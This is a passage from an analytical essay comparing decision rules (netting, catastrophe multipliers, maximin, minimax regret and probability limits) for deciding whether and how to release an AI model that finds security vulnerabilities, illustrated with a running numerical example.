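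Even the zero point is open to dispute. Standard cost-benefit analysis uses a single reference level, with harm below it and benefit above. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) proposes a range instead, within which a result is neither harm nor benefit. In its example, a birthday gift worth less than $15 harms the child, one worth more than $20 benefits the child, and anything in between is what people expect. In a release decision, someone might argue that a software company already owes its customers a certain level of security, so an AI model that helps it reach that level provides no benefit. The calculated defensive benefit would then be smaller, even though the model's effects were the same.

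Small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the total could grow exponentially if existing models serve as the baseline. If twenty developers each make a general release with the figures in the running example, and the effects add up, the yearly chance of catastrophe rises by about 2 percent and the total score is +100. Netting approves all twenty releases because it sets no limit on total risk. A different baseline won't satisfy people who find 2 percent a year intolerable, because they disagree with the rule itself.

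Williams and colleagues note that someone could combine two models with slightly different abilities to do more harm than either allows alone. If so, adding up twenty scores, each calculated as if the other models did not exist, would overstate the total benefit.

### Who gains and who pays

The +5 for general release is a total, and it could conceal large losses to some people. Suppose that big companies with security teams get most of the defensive benefit, while small firms, clinics and households bear most of the added damage. In billions of dollars a year, leaving catastrophe aside:

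| | Big companies | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 6 |
| Defenders first | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 4 |

Under netting, general release ranks higher because 6 is more than 4. The big companies could repay everyone else's $2 billion loss and still gain, but the rule doesn't require them to pay anything.

In *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, Hansson (2004) calls this method collectivist risk-weighing and describes it as the standard in conventional risk analysis. Ethical reviews of clinical trials use a much stricter, individualist standard, which requires that the benefits to each person outweigh the risks to that same person. A doctor may not endanger one patient to help a thousand others. Releasing to defenders first may meet this standard, but general release does not, at least without compensation. The official who objected to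 imposing a risk of disaster on people who never agreed to it was reasoning in a way closer to the individualist standard than to conventional risk analysis.

Both standards have long precedents, but these don't help much in choosing between them. Hansson finds that fields seem to differ because of tradition and social relations, and that the difference is hard to reconstruct from any consistent principle. Applied strictly, the individualist standard would forbid almost everything. Even giving defenders access first would probably leave some unlucky business worse off, and *Risk Ethics* observes that society could not function if people were forbidden to do things that put others at a small risk, such as driving.

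A compromise is to keep the subtraction but give more weight to some people's gains and losses. If a dollar counts three times as much for everyone else as for the big companies, general release scores 8 − 6 = 2 and defenders first scores 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. Any weight above 1.8 reverses the unweighted ranking. This answers much of the objection, but someone has to justify the weight, and the developer has to estimate who gains and who loses, which is harder than estimating the totals.

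### The laboratory's ranking and society's

The people who make most release decisions don't bear most of the consequences. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) divides the costs of easier hacking into direct losses from attacks, legal burdens, and spending on insurance and stronger security. These costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, so companies don't fully consider them when deciding on release. Commey models this by assuming that a private laboratory maximizes its profit minus some fraction of the harm.

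The running example shows how much the two rankings can differ. Suppose the chance of catastrophe under both kinds of release is ten times higher than in the first table. General release then scores −4 for society, and releasing to defenders first scores +3. Suppose also that the laboratory would earn $2 billion from general release and $0.3 billion from releasing to defenders first, and that it bears 5 percent of any change in harm.

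| | Laboratory | Society, including the profit |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 | −4 + 2 = −2 |
| Defenders first | 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 | 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 |

The laboratory would have to bear about 24 percent of the change in harm before it preferred to release to defenders first. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that deploy capable AI in their own operations. When part of the loss from a security breach falls on outsiders, a company deploys at least as much AI as would be best for society, and often more.

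Private incentives can also favor too much restriction. Commey notes that a laboratory that sells access keeps the subscription revenue and usage data whether or not restriction makes anyone safer. It may therefore restrict a model that society would be better off having. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) offers a proof that companies limit access to language models more than a social planner would, since restriction raises prices and cuts helpful side effects. The argument is less convincing for a model that finds vulnerabilities, because restriction also cuts harmful side effects, which may be larger than the helpful ones.

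Companies can also have commercial motives for releasing open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions making a capability cheap and common to encourage adoption or raise demand for a company's other products. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the business model, so an outside reviewer can't correct for it by always favoring caution or always favoring openness.

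Economists usually propose making the company pay for the harm through a tax or liability. If the payment equaled the expected net harm to others, the company would have a reason to rank its options by their value to society. Faivre and Cen favor such taxes in general but acknowledge that the expected harm from AI-enabled attacks is hard to know in advance. Setting the tax would therefore require the same estimates that the release decision lacks. Liability after the fact doesn't require a forecast, but bankruptcy limits what a company can be made to pay, and few companies could cover a trillion-dollar loss.

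### The price hidden in other rules

Supporters of netting can reply that every choice trades some harm for some benefit, and that their rule at least makes the accepted harm explicit. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of a government that allows new highways, knowing that people will die on them. The paper concludes that policy involves choosing between distributions of harm, even when the choice is only implicit. Withholding a model is also such a choice, because it allows attacks that the model would have helped to stop.

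An official's choice of release policy implies a price for avoiding catastrophe. Excluding catastrophe, general release has a net benefit of $6 billion a year and releasing to defenders first has a net benefit of $4 billion. Choosing defenders first therefore gives up $2 billion a year to lower the chance of catastrophe by 9 in 10,000, which makes sense only if avoiding the catastrophe is worth at least $2 billion / 0.0009, or about $2.2 trillion. Withholding gives up another $4 billion a year to remove the last 1 in 10,000, which implies a price of at least $40 trillion. Under netting, the price is $1 trillion, the amount of the loss.

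This is a strong reply to anyone who calls their preferred option simply "safe". Someone who would withhold the model but wouldn't pay anything close to $40 trillion to avoid a comparable disaster elsewhere needs to explain the difference. *Risk Ethics* raises a related objection to rules that forbid any risk above a fixed probability. It argues that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive the limit, and that setting one without regard to the benefits is implausible.

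But the reply doesn't establish that $1 trillion is the right price. The official who chooses defenders first may think that losing a trillion dollars at once is more than a thousand times as bad as losing a billion, or that the figure leaves out deaths. The reply also doesn't refute someone who would refuse the risk however large the benefit. Each refusal implies a minimum price, but that minimum rises without limit as the benefit grows, so there is no price at which the person would accept the risk.

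Netting also involves hidden value judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a frequent criticism that risk assessments contain hidden values which make people accept too much risk. In a release decision, these values can enter through the dollar value of a death, the choice of who counts, or the discount rate. At the rate Commey uses, a dollar of harm five years after the decision counts for 17 cents, and the simulations never vary that rate.

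## Weighting bad outcomes more heavily and judging by the worst case

Someone who thinks netting gives too little weight to the chance of catastrophe can still subtract losses from gains, but first multiply the expected loss from catastrophe by a number k greater than 1. (This k is unrelated to the discount rate in Commey's model.) In the running example, general release then scores 12 − 6 − k, or 6 − k, and releasing to defenders first scores 5 − 1 − 0.1k, or 4 − 0.1k, in billions of dollars a year.

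| k | General release | Defenders first | Withhold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.9 | 0 | General release |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 0 | Defenders first |
| 10 | −4 | 3 | 0 | Defenders first |
| 50 | −44 | −1 | 0 | Withhold |

The choice moves to releasing to defenders first when k passes about 2.2, and to withholding when k passes 40. These thresholds are equivalent to the previous section's prices of $2.2 trillion and $40 trillion for avoiding a $1 trillion loss.

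Two officials who set k at 5 and at 30 would both choose early access, so they don't need to settle their disagreement about k. Early access ranks first over such a wide range of k only because it carries a tenth of the catastrophe risk of general release. If it carried half, it would score 4 − 0.5k and rank first only for k between 4 and 8.

The rule is still compensatory. At k = 10 it rejects general release, but if the release prevented $50 billion of harm instead of $12 billion, the score would be 34 and the rule would approve it.

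### Two ways to derive the multiplier

Money matters more to people who have less of it. Economists represent this with a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less well-being than the one before. A large loss therefore hurts more than the same total spread as small losses among people who stay well off. In a common version, the well-being from income c is c^(1−a)/(1−a), or the logarithm of c when a is 1. A higher a means well-being falls faster as income shrinks. The table shows how much more each dollar of a loss counts than a dollar of a very small loss to the same people.

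| Size of the loss | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thirtieth of income | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Half of income | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |

A trillion-dollar loss spread evenly over a $30 trillion economy is a loss of one thirtieth, so concave utility barely changes the result of netting. If the loss instead fell on one region and halved its income, concave utility with a = 3 could shift the choice to releasing to defenders first. An analyst who relies on this argument therefore has to say who would bear the catastrophe.

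*Expected shortfall* is another way to get a multiplier. It averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 percent.

| Outcomes averaged | General release | Defenders first | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Worst 10% | −4 | 3 | 0 |
| Worst 1% | −94 | −6 | 0 |
| Worst 0.1% | −994 | −96 | 0 |

Averaging over the worst 10 percent of outcomes gives the same scores as k = 10, because catastrophe makes up ten times as large a share of the outcomes being averaged. Since k is 1 divided by the share, the choice moves to defenders first when the share falls to 45 percent and to withholding when it falls to 2.5 percent. Picking the share therefore takes the same judgment as picking k, though "the worst 1 percent" sounds more technical than "multiply by 100". The equivalence ends once the share is smaller than the chance of catastrophe, because the score then no longer depends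 on that chance. In the last row, general release would score −994 even if its chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10.

### Whether extra weight is rational

Standard decision theory allows caution only through a concave utility function. Once that function captures how bad each outcome is, a rational person averages the utilities by probability, and weighting the bad outcomes again is a mistake.

Buchak (2019) disagrees in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. In Buchak's theory, people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, yet reasonably differ on how much to care about improving the worst outcomes compared with improving the best ones. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower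 than p, improvements count for less and the worst outcome counts for more.

With dollars standing in for utility, general release leads to −994 in a catastrophe and +6 otherwise, so it scores

−994 + r(0.999) × 1,000

Using r(p) = p^2.5, a function Buchak discusses, this comes to 3.50. The defenders-first option scores 3.75, so it ranks higher. For losses this rare, the exponent is almost exactly equal to k.

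Buchak's example compares unrestricted industry with limits on carbon emissions. For future people, unrestricted industry has a 5 percent chance of an outcome worth −10,000 and a 95 percent chance of one worth +500. Limits have a 1 percent chance of −10,000 and a 99 percent chance of 0. Expected utility favors industry, which scores −25 while limits score −100. With the exponent of 2.5, limits score higher, at about −248 compared with −764 for industry.

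Buchak suggests, while calling the figure very speculative, that caring about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. The exponent of 2.5 gives the worse half nearly five times the weight of the better half. Withholding would require an exponent of 40, which leaves the better half with practically no weight.

But the five-to-one ratio doesn't limit k, because r need not be a power of p. Someone could give the worst thousandth of outcomes 4 percent of the weight and spread the rest evenly. Their k would be 40, yet they would give the worse half of outcomes only about 8 percent more weight than the better half. Buchak's theory therefore shows that a k above 1 can be rational, but a limit on k would need a separate judgment about very rare outcomes.

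Buchak also argues that when a decision puts other people at risk and we don't know how cautious they are, we should choose as if they were as cautious as a reasonable person can be. For example, a carpool driver who finds the back seat belts broken needs the passengers' permission before driving them, but doesn't need permission to arrive late because of the repair. This fits the complaint that a developer exposes people to a disaster they never agreed to. Buchak admits to not knowing why caution should be the default. This default is also harder to defend for AI release than for the carpool, because delaying a release allows break-ins that the model would have prevented, and their victims didn't agree to the delay either.

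### Uncertain probabilities and fat tails

So far k has represented an attitude to known probabilities. People may also want extra caution because nobody knows the probabilities, which decision theorists call *ambiguity*. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak, 2023) describes a common method for handling ambiguity. The method is to calculate the expected value under the most and the least favorable probabilities and give more weight to the lower result.

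Suppose again that the yearly chance of catastrophe is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 under general release, and a tenth of that under defenders first. General release then scores between −4 and 5, and defenders first between 3 and 3.9. Putting 75 percent of the weight on the lower score in each range gives −1.75 for general release and about 3.2 for defenders first. For general release, this is the same as using a yearly chance of catastrophe of 7.75 in 1,000.

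Ambiguity aversion also penalizes uncertain benefits. If the harm prevented by general release could be anywhere from 6 to 18, the same weights would lower its value from 12 to 9, even though no catastrophe is involved. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk aversion supports precaution better than ambiguity aversion does, partly because it identifies the ethical facts that matter to supporters of precaution.

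Weitzman argues that the expected loss itself may be much larger than it looks if the distribution of losses has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of more extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially. The running example has only one size of catastrophe, but suppose attacks ten and a hundred times as harmful are also possible.

| Loss | Chance if it falls tenfold each time | Expected loss ($ billion) | Chance if it falls a hundredfold each time | Expected loss ($ billion) |
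|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 |

If the chance falls tenfold with each row, the three rows add up to an expected loss of $3 billion. A developer who modeled only the first row would need a k of 3 to correct for the omission, which is enough to change the choice to defenders first. If the rows continued in this pattern without end, the expected loss would be infinite.

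Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that experience can't rule out such tails, because extreme disasters are too rare for us to learn how likely they are. If the value of an extra dollar also grows without limit as income approaches zero, society should sacrifice almost anything to be slightly better off in the worst outcomes. To get a finite answer, Weitzman puts a value on avoiding the end of civilization, much as safety agencies put a value on preventing one death. The answer then depends heavily on that value, which is presumably huge.

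Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that a fat tail isn't enough to make expected utility infinitely negative. Suppose the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^m, so that a smaller m means a fatter tail, and utility is −c^(1−a). Expected utility is finite whenever a is less than m + 2. With m = 1.5 and a = 2.5 it is finite, and with m = 1 and a = 3.5 it is not. The infinite result therefore needs a very fat tail, very strong aversion to loss, or both. It also implies, absurdly, that society would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision.

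Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's theorem contains no policy choice. If the worst disasters are equally likely under every policy, they cancel out of the comparison. A fat tail in the overall losses from cyberattacks is therefore a reason to withhold a model only if releasing it makes the extreme losses more likely.

Nordhaus suggests checking whether the best policy keeps changing as rarer events enter the analysis. In the hundredfold column, general release remains the best choice however many rows a developer adds. In the tenfold column, adding the third row makes releasing to defenders first the best choice, if early access still carries a tenth of the risk in every row. Withholding would become the best choice only after about 40 rows. Long before that, the losses would exceed the world's wealth, so the argument for withholding would have to be based on lost lives rather than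 property.

Irreversibility is another common argument for a high k. A developer that withholds a model this year can release it next year, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. That is a good reason to estimate the lasting damage carefully, but once the estimate includes that damage, raising k to account for it counts it twice. Raising k for fat tails or concave utility also counts them twice if the estimate already includes them.

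A high k can also favor release. Suppose attackers already have some chance of causing the catastrophe with existing tools, and general release lets defenders fix flaws that make it possible. If those fixes lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by 2 in 1,000 and attackers' use of the model raises it by 1 in 1,000, general release scores 6 + k. Buchak compares preventive measures like these to insurance and shows that the more weight people put on bad outcomes, the more they should pay for them. An analyst therefore biases the comparison by applying the multiplier only to catastrophes a model might cause and not to those it might prevent.

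### Maximin and the reversal

As the share of outcomes averaged in expected shortfall shrinks toward zero, only the worst outcome counts. The *maximin* rule picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It uses probabilities only to determine which outcomes are possible.

| Worst outcome, in $ billion | General release | Defenders first | Withhold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only release can cause the catastrophe | −994 | −996 | 0 | Withhold |
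| It can also happen without release | −994 | −996 | −1,000 | General release |

In the first row, only withholding rules out the catastrophe, so the rule selects it. In the second row, no option rules it out, so the ordinary net benefits of 6, 4 and 0 decide the ranking. The rule's choice changes from the most restrictive option to the least restrictive, skipping the option in between.

This matters because other companies often have similar models. If attackers could get the same ability from a rival, the catastrophe is possible whatever the developer does, and maximin recommends general release even if that would raise the chance of catastrophe from one in a million to one in two. "Someone else will release it anyway" is therefore a decisive argument under maximin, no matter how much this release would add to the danger.

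Under netting, a rival's model affects the release decision only to the extent that it changes the estimates, and irreversible losses still count against release. At Commey's discount rate, preventing a one-time expected loss of $10 billion justifies giving up to $3.5 billion a year in net benefit.

The second row's result also depends on estimating the size of the catastrophe to within 1 percent, which nobody can do for a continental blackout. If the blackout did 1 percent more damage under general release than under the other options, the worst outcome under general release would be −1,004, and defenders first would rank highest.

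Under maximin, benefits can justify the risk in the first row only if release would prevent more than $1,006 billion of harm a year, which is the full harm from the catastrophe plus the ordinary damage. The threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion.

### Precaution and the conditions for maximin

Many philosophers have read maximin as a precise version of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against serious harm before science has proved the danger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known statements of the principle, neither of which specifies how much benefit to give up to avoid harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full certainty about serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, so a developer couldn't skip a cost-effective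 safeguard because the 1-in-1,000 figure is a guess. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, so the developer would have to show that the release was safe.

Maximin gives up far too much when used as a general rule. In the encyclopedia's example, one option yields 7 or 6 depending on the circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15. Buchak calls maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to better outcomes.

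The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore defends it only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. The probabilities are unknown or extremely unreliable.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

The running example may meet the first and third conditions if the catastrophe can happen only through release, and the fourth is a question for experts. The second is the hardest to meet because withholding would give up $4 billion to $6 billion a year of prevented harm, some of it to hospitals, and few people would say they care little about that.

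Gardiner's conditions prevent the reversal because they imply that the guaranteed minimum must be acceptable. When rivals have similar models, every option can end in catastrophe, so no acceptable minimum exists. Gardiner's version of maximin then doesn't apply, whereas unrestricted maximin recommends general release. A developer who wants to defend releasing a model on the grounds that the disaster might happen anyway can't use Gardiner's version and has to find another rule.

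*There is no core to precaution* objects to Gardiner's whole approach. It uses the practices of navigation systems to argue that people take precautions in many different ways, which no single decision rule can capture. For a release decision, that would mean judging safeguards, staged access and monitoring on their own merits rather than ranking them with one formula.

### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage found maximin too pessimistic and proposed *minimax regret* as an alternative in 1951 (Dominitz and Manski, 2025, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*). An option's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best option available in the same circumstances, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Neither rule needs probabilities, but only minimax regret counts forgone benefits.

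The calculation starts with a list of "states", meaning the possible facts about the world that the decision-maker doesn't know. The table gives each option's outcome in billions of dollars, with its regret in parentheses.

| State | General release | Defenders first | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 6 (0) | 4 (2) | 0 (6) |
| Catastrophe only under general release | −994 (998) | 4 (0) | 0 (4) |
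| Catastrophe under either release | −994 (994) | −996 (996) | 0 (0) |
| *Largest regret* | *998* | *996* | *6* |

Withholding wins if the developer includes the third state, in which early access causes a catastrophe. If the developer decides that this can't happen and drops the state, the largest regrets are 998, 2 and 6, and the defenders-first option wins. In the running example, early access has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, so the choice depends on whether the developer counts a chance that small as possible.

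Adding states changes the result again.

| States on the list | General release | Defenders first | Withhold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three above | 998 | 996 | 6 | Withhold |
| The three, plus a catastrophe that happens whatever the developer does | 998 | 996 | 6 | Withhold |
| The three, plus a catastrophe that only general release prevents | 998 | 1,002 | 1,006 | General release |

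An unavoidable catastrophe doesn't affect minimax regret, because it lowers every option's outcome equally. The rule's recommendation therefore doesn't reverse merely because rivals have similar models, as maximin's does. It can reverse if general release would have given the model to a defender who could have stopped the attack, which is at least something the release changes.

Still, each of the three options comes out best under some plausible list of possible states. Dominitz and Manski warn that the chosen action can vary markedly with which states are considered. They think a list can go wrong by leaving out credible possibilities or including ones the evidence rules out. Someone who wants a particular answer can usually get it by arguing about which remote possibilities belong on the list.

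Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different precautionary choices, as in the example of a dying lake that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Sven Ove Hansson. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary, or fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. Under maximin, the better choice is to do nothing, because the worst outcome is −12 without treatment and −17 if treatment fails. Under minimax regret, the better choice is to treat the lake, because the largest regret is 5 from treating it and 7 from doing nothing. Hansson sides with maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

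Climate researchers currently use the rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to choose an emissions policy when climate and economic models disagree and nobody knows which is right. Release decisions pose a similar problem, but there is no comparable set of tested models to define the possible states of the world.

Minimax regret can also recommend a mixture of options. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a formula for dividing a population between two treatments when it is unclear which is better. If withholding yields 0 and general release yields between −994 and 6, the share of users who should get access under this formula is 6/(6 + 994), or 0.6 percent. But the formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, and a single criminal group with access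 might be enough to cause the catastrophe. A small pilot therefore limits that risk only if the developer chooses and monitors the users.

In its usual form, the rule gives a dollar lost through wrongful release the same weight as a dollar lost through wrongful withholding. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) shows that significance tests weight the two kinds of mistake very unequally. In a standard statistical model, adopting a policy only if it passes a one-sided test at the 5 percent level amounts to minimax regret with losses from mistaken approval weighted about 102 times as heavily as losses from mistaken rejection. At the 1 percent level, the weight is about 970. An agency that required statistically significant proof of net benefit before a release would therefore be far more cautious than it might realize. This weight applies to every loss from a mistaken approval, not only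 catastrophes, so it isn't directly comparable to k.

### Unknown facts and real opponents

Game theorists also use "minimax" for a choice against an opponent who wants the opposite outcome, such as an attacker in a zero-sum game with a defender. The two uses are mathematically similar. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a paper on training AI agents, restates minimax regret as a game in which an adversary sees the agent's policy and then chooses the situations that maximize the policy's regret. Unlike the attackers in a release decision, this adversary is only a mathematical device.

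Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and one of them has an unpatched flaw. A power failure that hits one server at random has a one in a thousand chance of hitting that one, but a hacker who can scan them all will target it. Planning for the worst case makes sense against the hacker, whose search makes the worst case likely. That reason doesn't apply to unknown facts, such as whether a regional power grid could recover from an attack within a day, because no adversary selects the worst answer and releasing a model doesn't make the answer worse.

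Real attackers also react to the release, and most of them aren't trying to do as much damage as possible. A ransomware gang wants its victims solvent enough to pay. If early access protects large banks, the gang may move on to small clinics. An analyst should therefore work out how each group of attackers would respond to each release option and put the resulting harm in the table of outcomes. If the analyst then uses maximin or minimax regret, the rule applies only to the facts that are still unknown.

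## Putting catastrophe first: lexical priority and probability limits

Netting lets a large enough benefit justify any chance of catastrophe, and maximin ignores how small the chance is. People who reject both can compare the options' chances of catastrophe first, and use benefits only to choose among options with equal chances. This is called *lexical priority*, after the ordering of words in a dictionary, where a word's second letter affects its position only among words with the same first letter.

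In the strict version, a developer picks the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and uses benefits only to break ties. In the running example, withholding adds no chance of catastrophe, early access for defenders adds 1 in 10,000 a year, and general release adds 1 in 1,000. The developer therefore withholds, and would still withhold if early access added only a 1 in a billion chance and prevented $500 billion of harm.

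Decision theorists can put catastrophe first by giving each option two scores, one for catastrophe and one for everything else, and comparing the second scores only if the first are equal. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses such scores to state the precautionary principle mathematically, in reply to a philosopher who treats it as purely qualitative.

The limit version starts with a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. The developer discards every option above the limit and applies netting to the rest.

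| Limit on the added yearly chance | Options left | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | All three | General release |
| 1 in 5,000 | Withhold, defenders first | Defenders first |
| 1 in 50,000 | Withhold | Withhold |

With a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the probability of catastrophe, releasing to defenders first beats withholding by 3.9 to 0. The developer rules out general release before considering benefits, so it would stay excluded even if the harm it prevented rose from $12 billion to $500 billion. Among the remaining options, each dollar of prevented harm still offsets a dollar of added harm.

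### Precedents in ethics and safety regulation

Some moral theories give rights this kind of priority. *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* mentions the view that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person, even to save the rest of the world. John Rawls made lexical order well known in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which puts equal basic liberties ahead of economic gains. Rawls saw that the first principle in such an order has to make a definite demand that people can meet in full, or the later principles never come into play. Keeping catastrophe under a limit on its probability is such a demand, but minimizing that probability is not, since there is nearly always some way to make a catastrophe slightly less likely.

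Safety regulators use limits in this way, with cost-benefit reasoning below them. British companies often take their limits from *Reducing risks, protecting people*, a guide by the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator. The safety consultants Burnup and Smith describe the usual three regions: unacceptable risk, risk that is tolerable if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and broadly acceptable risk. For a nuclear plant, Koessler and colleagues put the boundaries at a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of death for a member of the public. Between those boundaries, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Operators therefore have to spend more than a dollar to prevent a dollar of harm, much as they would under a multiplier.

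Those boundaries protect individuals. An AI catastrophe is closer to what regulators call societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many people, and regulators agree much less on limits for that. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, for moving dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for Swiss tunnels and fixed installations. The Dutch nuclear limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each tenfold rise in deaths. Enforcement can also be weak. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major industrial accidents could happen, states a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk and asks companies to take cheap measures voluntarily.

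If the blackout in the running example killed 1,000 people, all these societal limits would rule out even early access for defenders, which has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing it. A developer who applied these limits would therefore withhold the model. But withholding a model may let attackers exploit flaws that defenders would have fixed, whereas refusing to license a tunnel doesn't make tunnel disasters more likely.

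### The price a limit implies

As with netting, a developer who chooses defenders first over general release implicitly puts a minimum price on avoiding the catastrophe, which is $2.2 trillion in the running example. A developer who multiplies catastrophic losses by 5 always sets that price at $5 trillion. Under a probability limit of 1 in 5,000, the minimum price depends on the benefits the developer gives up.

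| Harm prevented by general release ($ billion) | Minimum price implied by choosing defenders first |
|---|---|
| 12 | $2.2 trillion |
| 50 | $44 trillion |
| 500 | $544 trillion |

The last figure is several years of world economic output. Two developers who follow the same limit can therefore act as if avoiding the same disaster were worth very different amounts.

Koessler and colleagues offer a partial answer. They note that guidance in other industries often forbids counting benefits once a risk is above the limit, but they take this to apply to using a limit and say that whoever sets it should always consider benefits. For instance, if a regulator expects a typical release to be worth $4 billion a year and values the harm from a catastrophe at $20 trillion, the expected harm equals the benefit when the annual chance of catastrophe is 1 in 5,000.

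A limit set this way nets benefits against harms in advance for a typical model, so it gives the wrong answer for unusual ones. If general release prevented $50 billion of harm, it would come out ahead at the regulator's own price, by 24 (44 − 20) to 2 (4 − 2), but the limit would still rule it out. Defenders of the limit have to argue that such mistakes do less harm than letting developers weigh each case.

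### Reasons to decide in advance

One reason to put catastrophe first is that nobody can correct a catastrophic mistake. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists speed and irreversibility among the features that set extreme risks apart, because developers may have no time to react. A company that underestimates ransomware losses will see them rise and can tighten access, but it may have no clear evidence that it underestimated the risk of a rare disaster until the disaster happens.

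A limit also makes the decision less dependent on estimates of benefit. An error in the estimate of prevented harm can easily change the choice under netting, but it doesn't affect whether the limit allows general release. However, the decision depends far more on the estimated chance of catastrophe, which is the least reliable number in the example. Suppose the developer thinks that giving defenders early access is equally likely to carry a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The average is 5.5 in 10,000, so a limit of 1 in 5,000 rules out early access too, and the developer withholds. Netting would still rank early access above withholding. Koessler and colleagues consider the difficulty of estimating risk the main argument against relying on limits.

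Commercial pressure is probably the best reason to fix the limit beforehand. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable. A limit fixed beforehand prevents that, but it gives companies a reason to produce lower estimates. The laboratory in the earlier example would earn $1.7 billion more from general release than from early access, so it would have a large incentive to revise a chance of 10 in 10,000 down to 2 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having different people estimate each step of an attack so that nobody can manipulate the overall estimate.

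They would also prefer regulators to set the limit, since companies don't bear most of the harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that developers can use the language of safety thresholds to make claims nobody can verify, because society has never agreed on a tolerable level of AI risk.

### Proposals for AI

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies first define risk thresholds, but did not propose a number. One such threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Companies would then use the risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. They would base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests of what a model can do are more reliable than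 estimates of risk.

Koessler and colleagues propose a rule weaker than lexical priority, because they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a threshold might oblige a company to run more tests or to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. A company could even keep a capability threshold that looks too loose given the risk estimates, if the capability has substantial benefits.

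Few people have since put a number on the probability limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that AI thresholds still depend largely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends stating the maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity. Company policies rarely do this, even when they appear to set limits.

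In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell starts from an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown of 1 in 10 million a year and concludes that the limit for human extinction should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. The result depends on the starting figure. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), American reactor designers must show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years. Making that figure 10 to 100 times stricter, as Russell does with his, gives 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. Few people would call that strict enough for extinction, so the analogy with reactors can't justify Russell's limit on its own.

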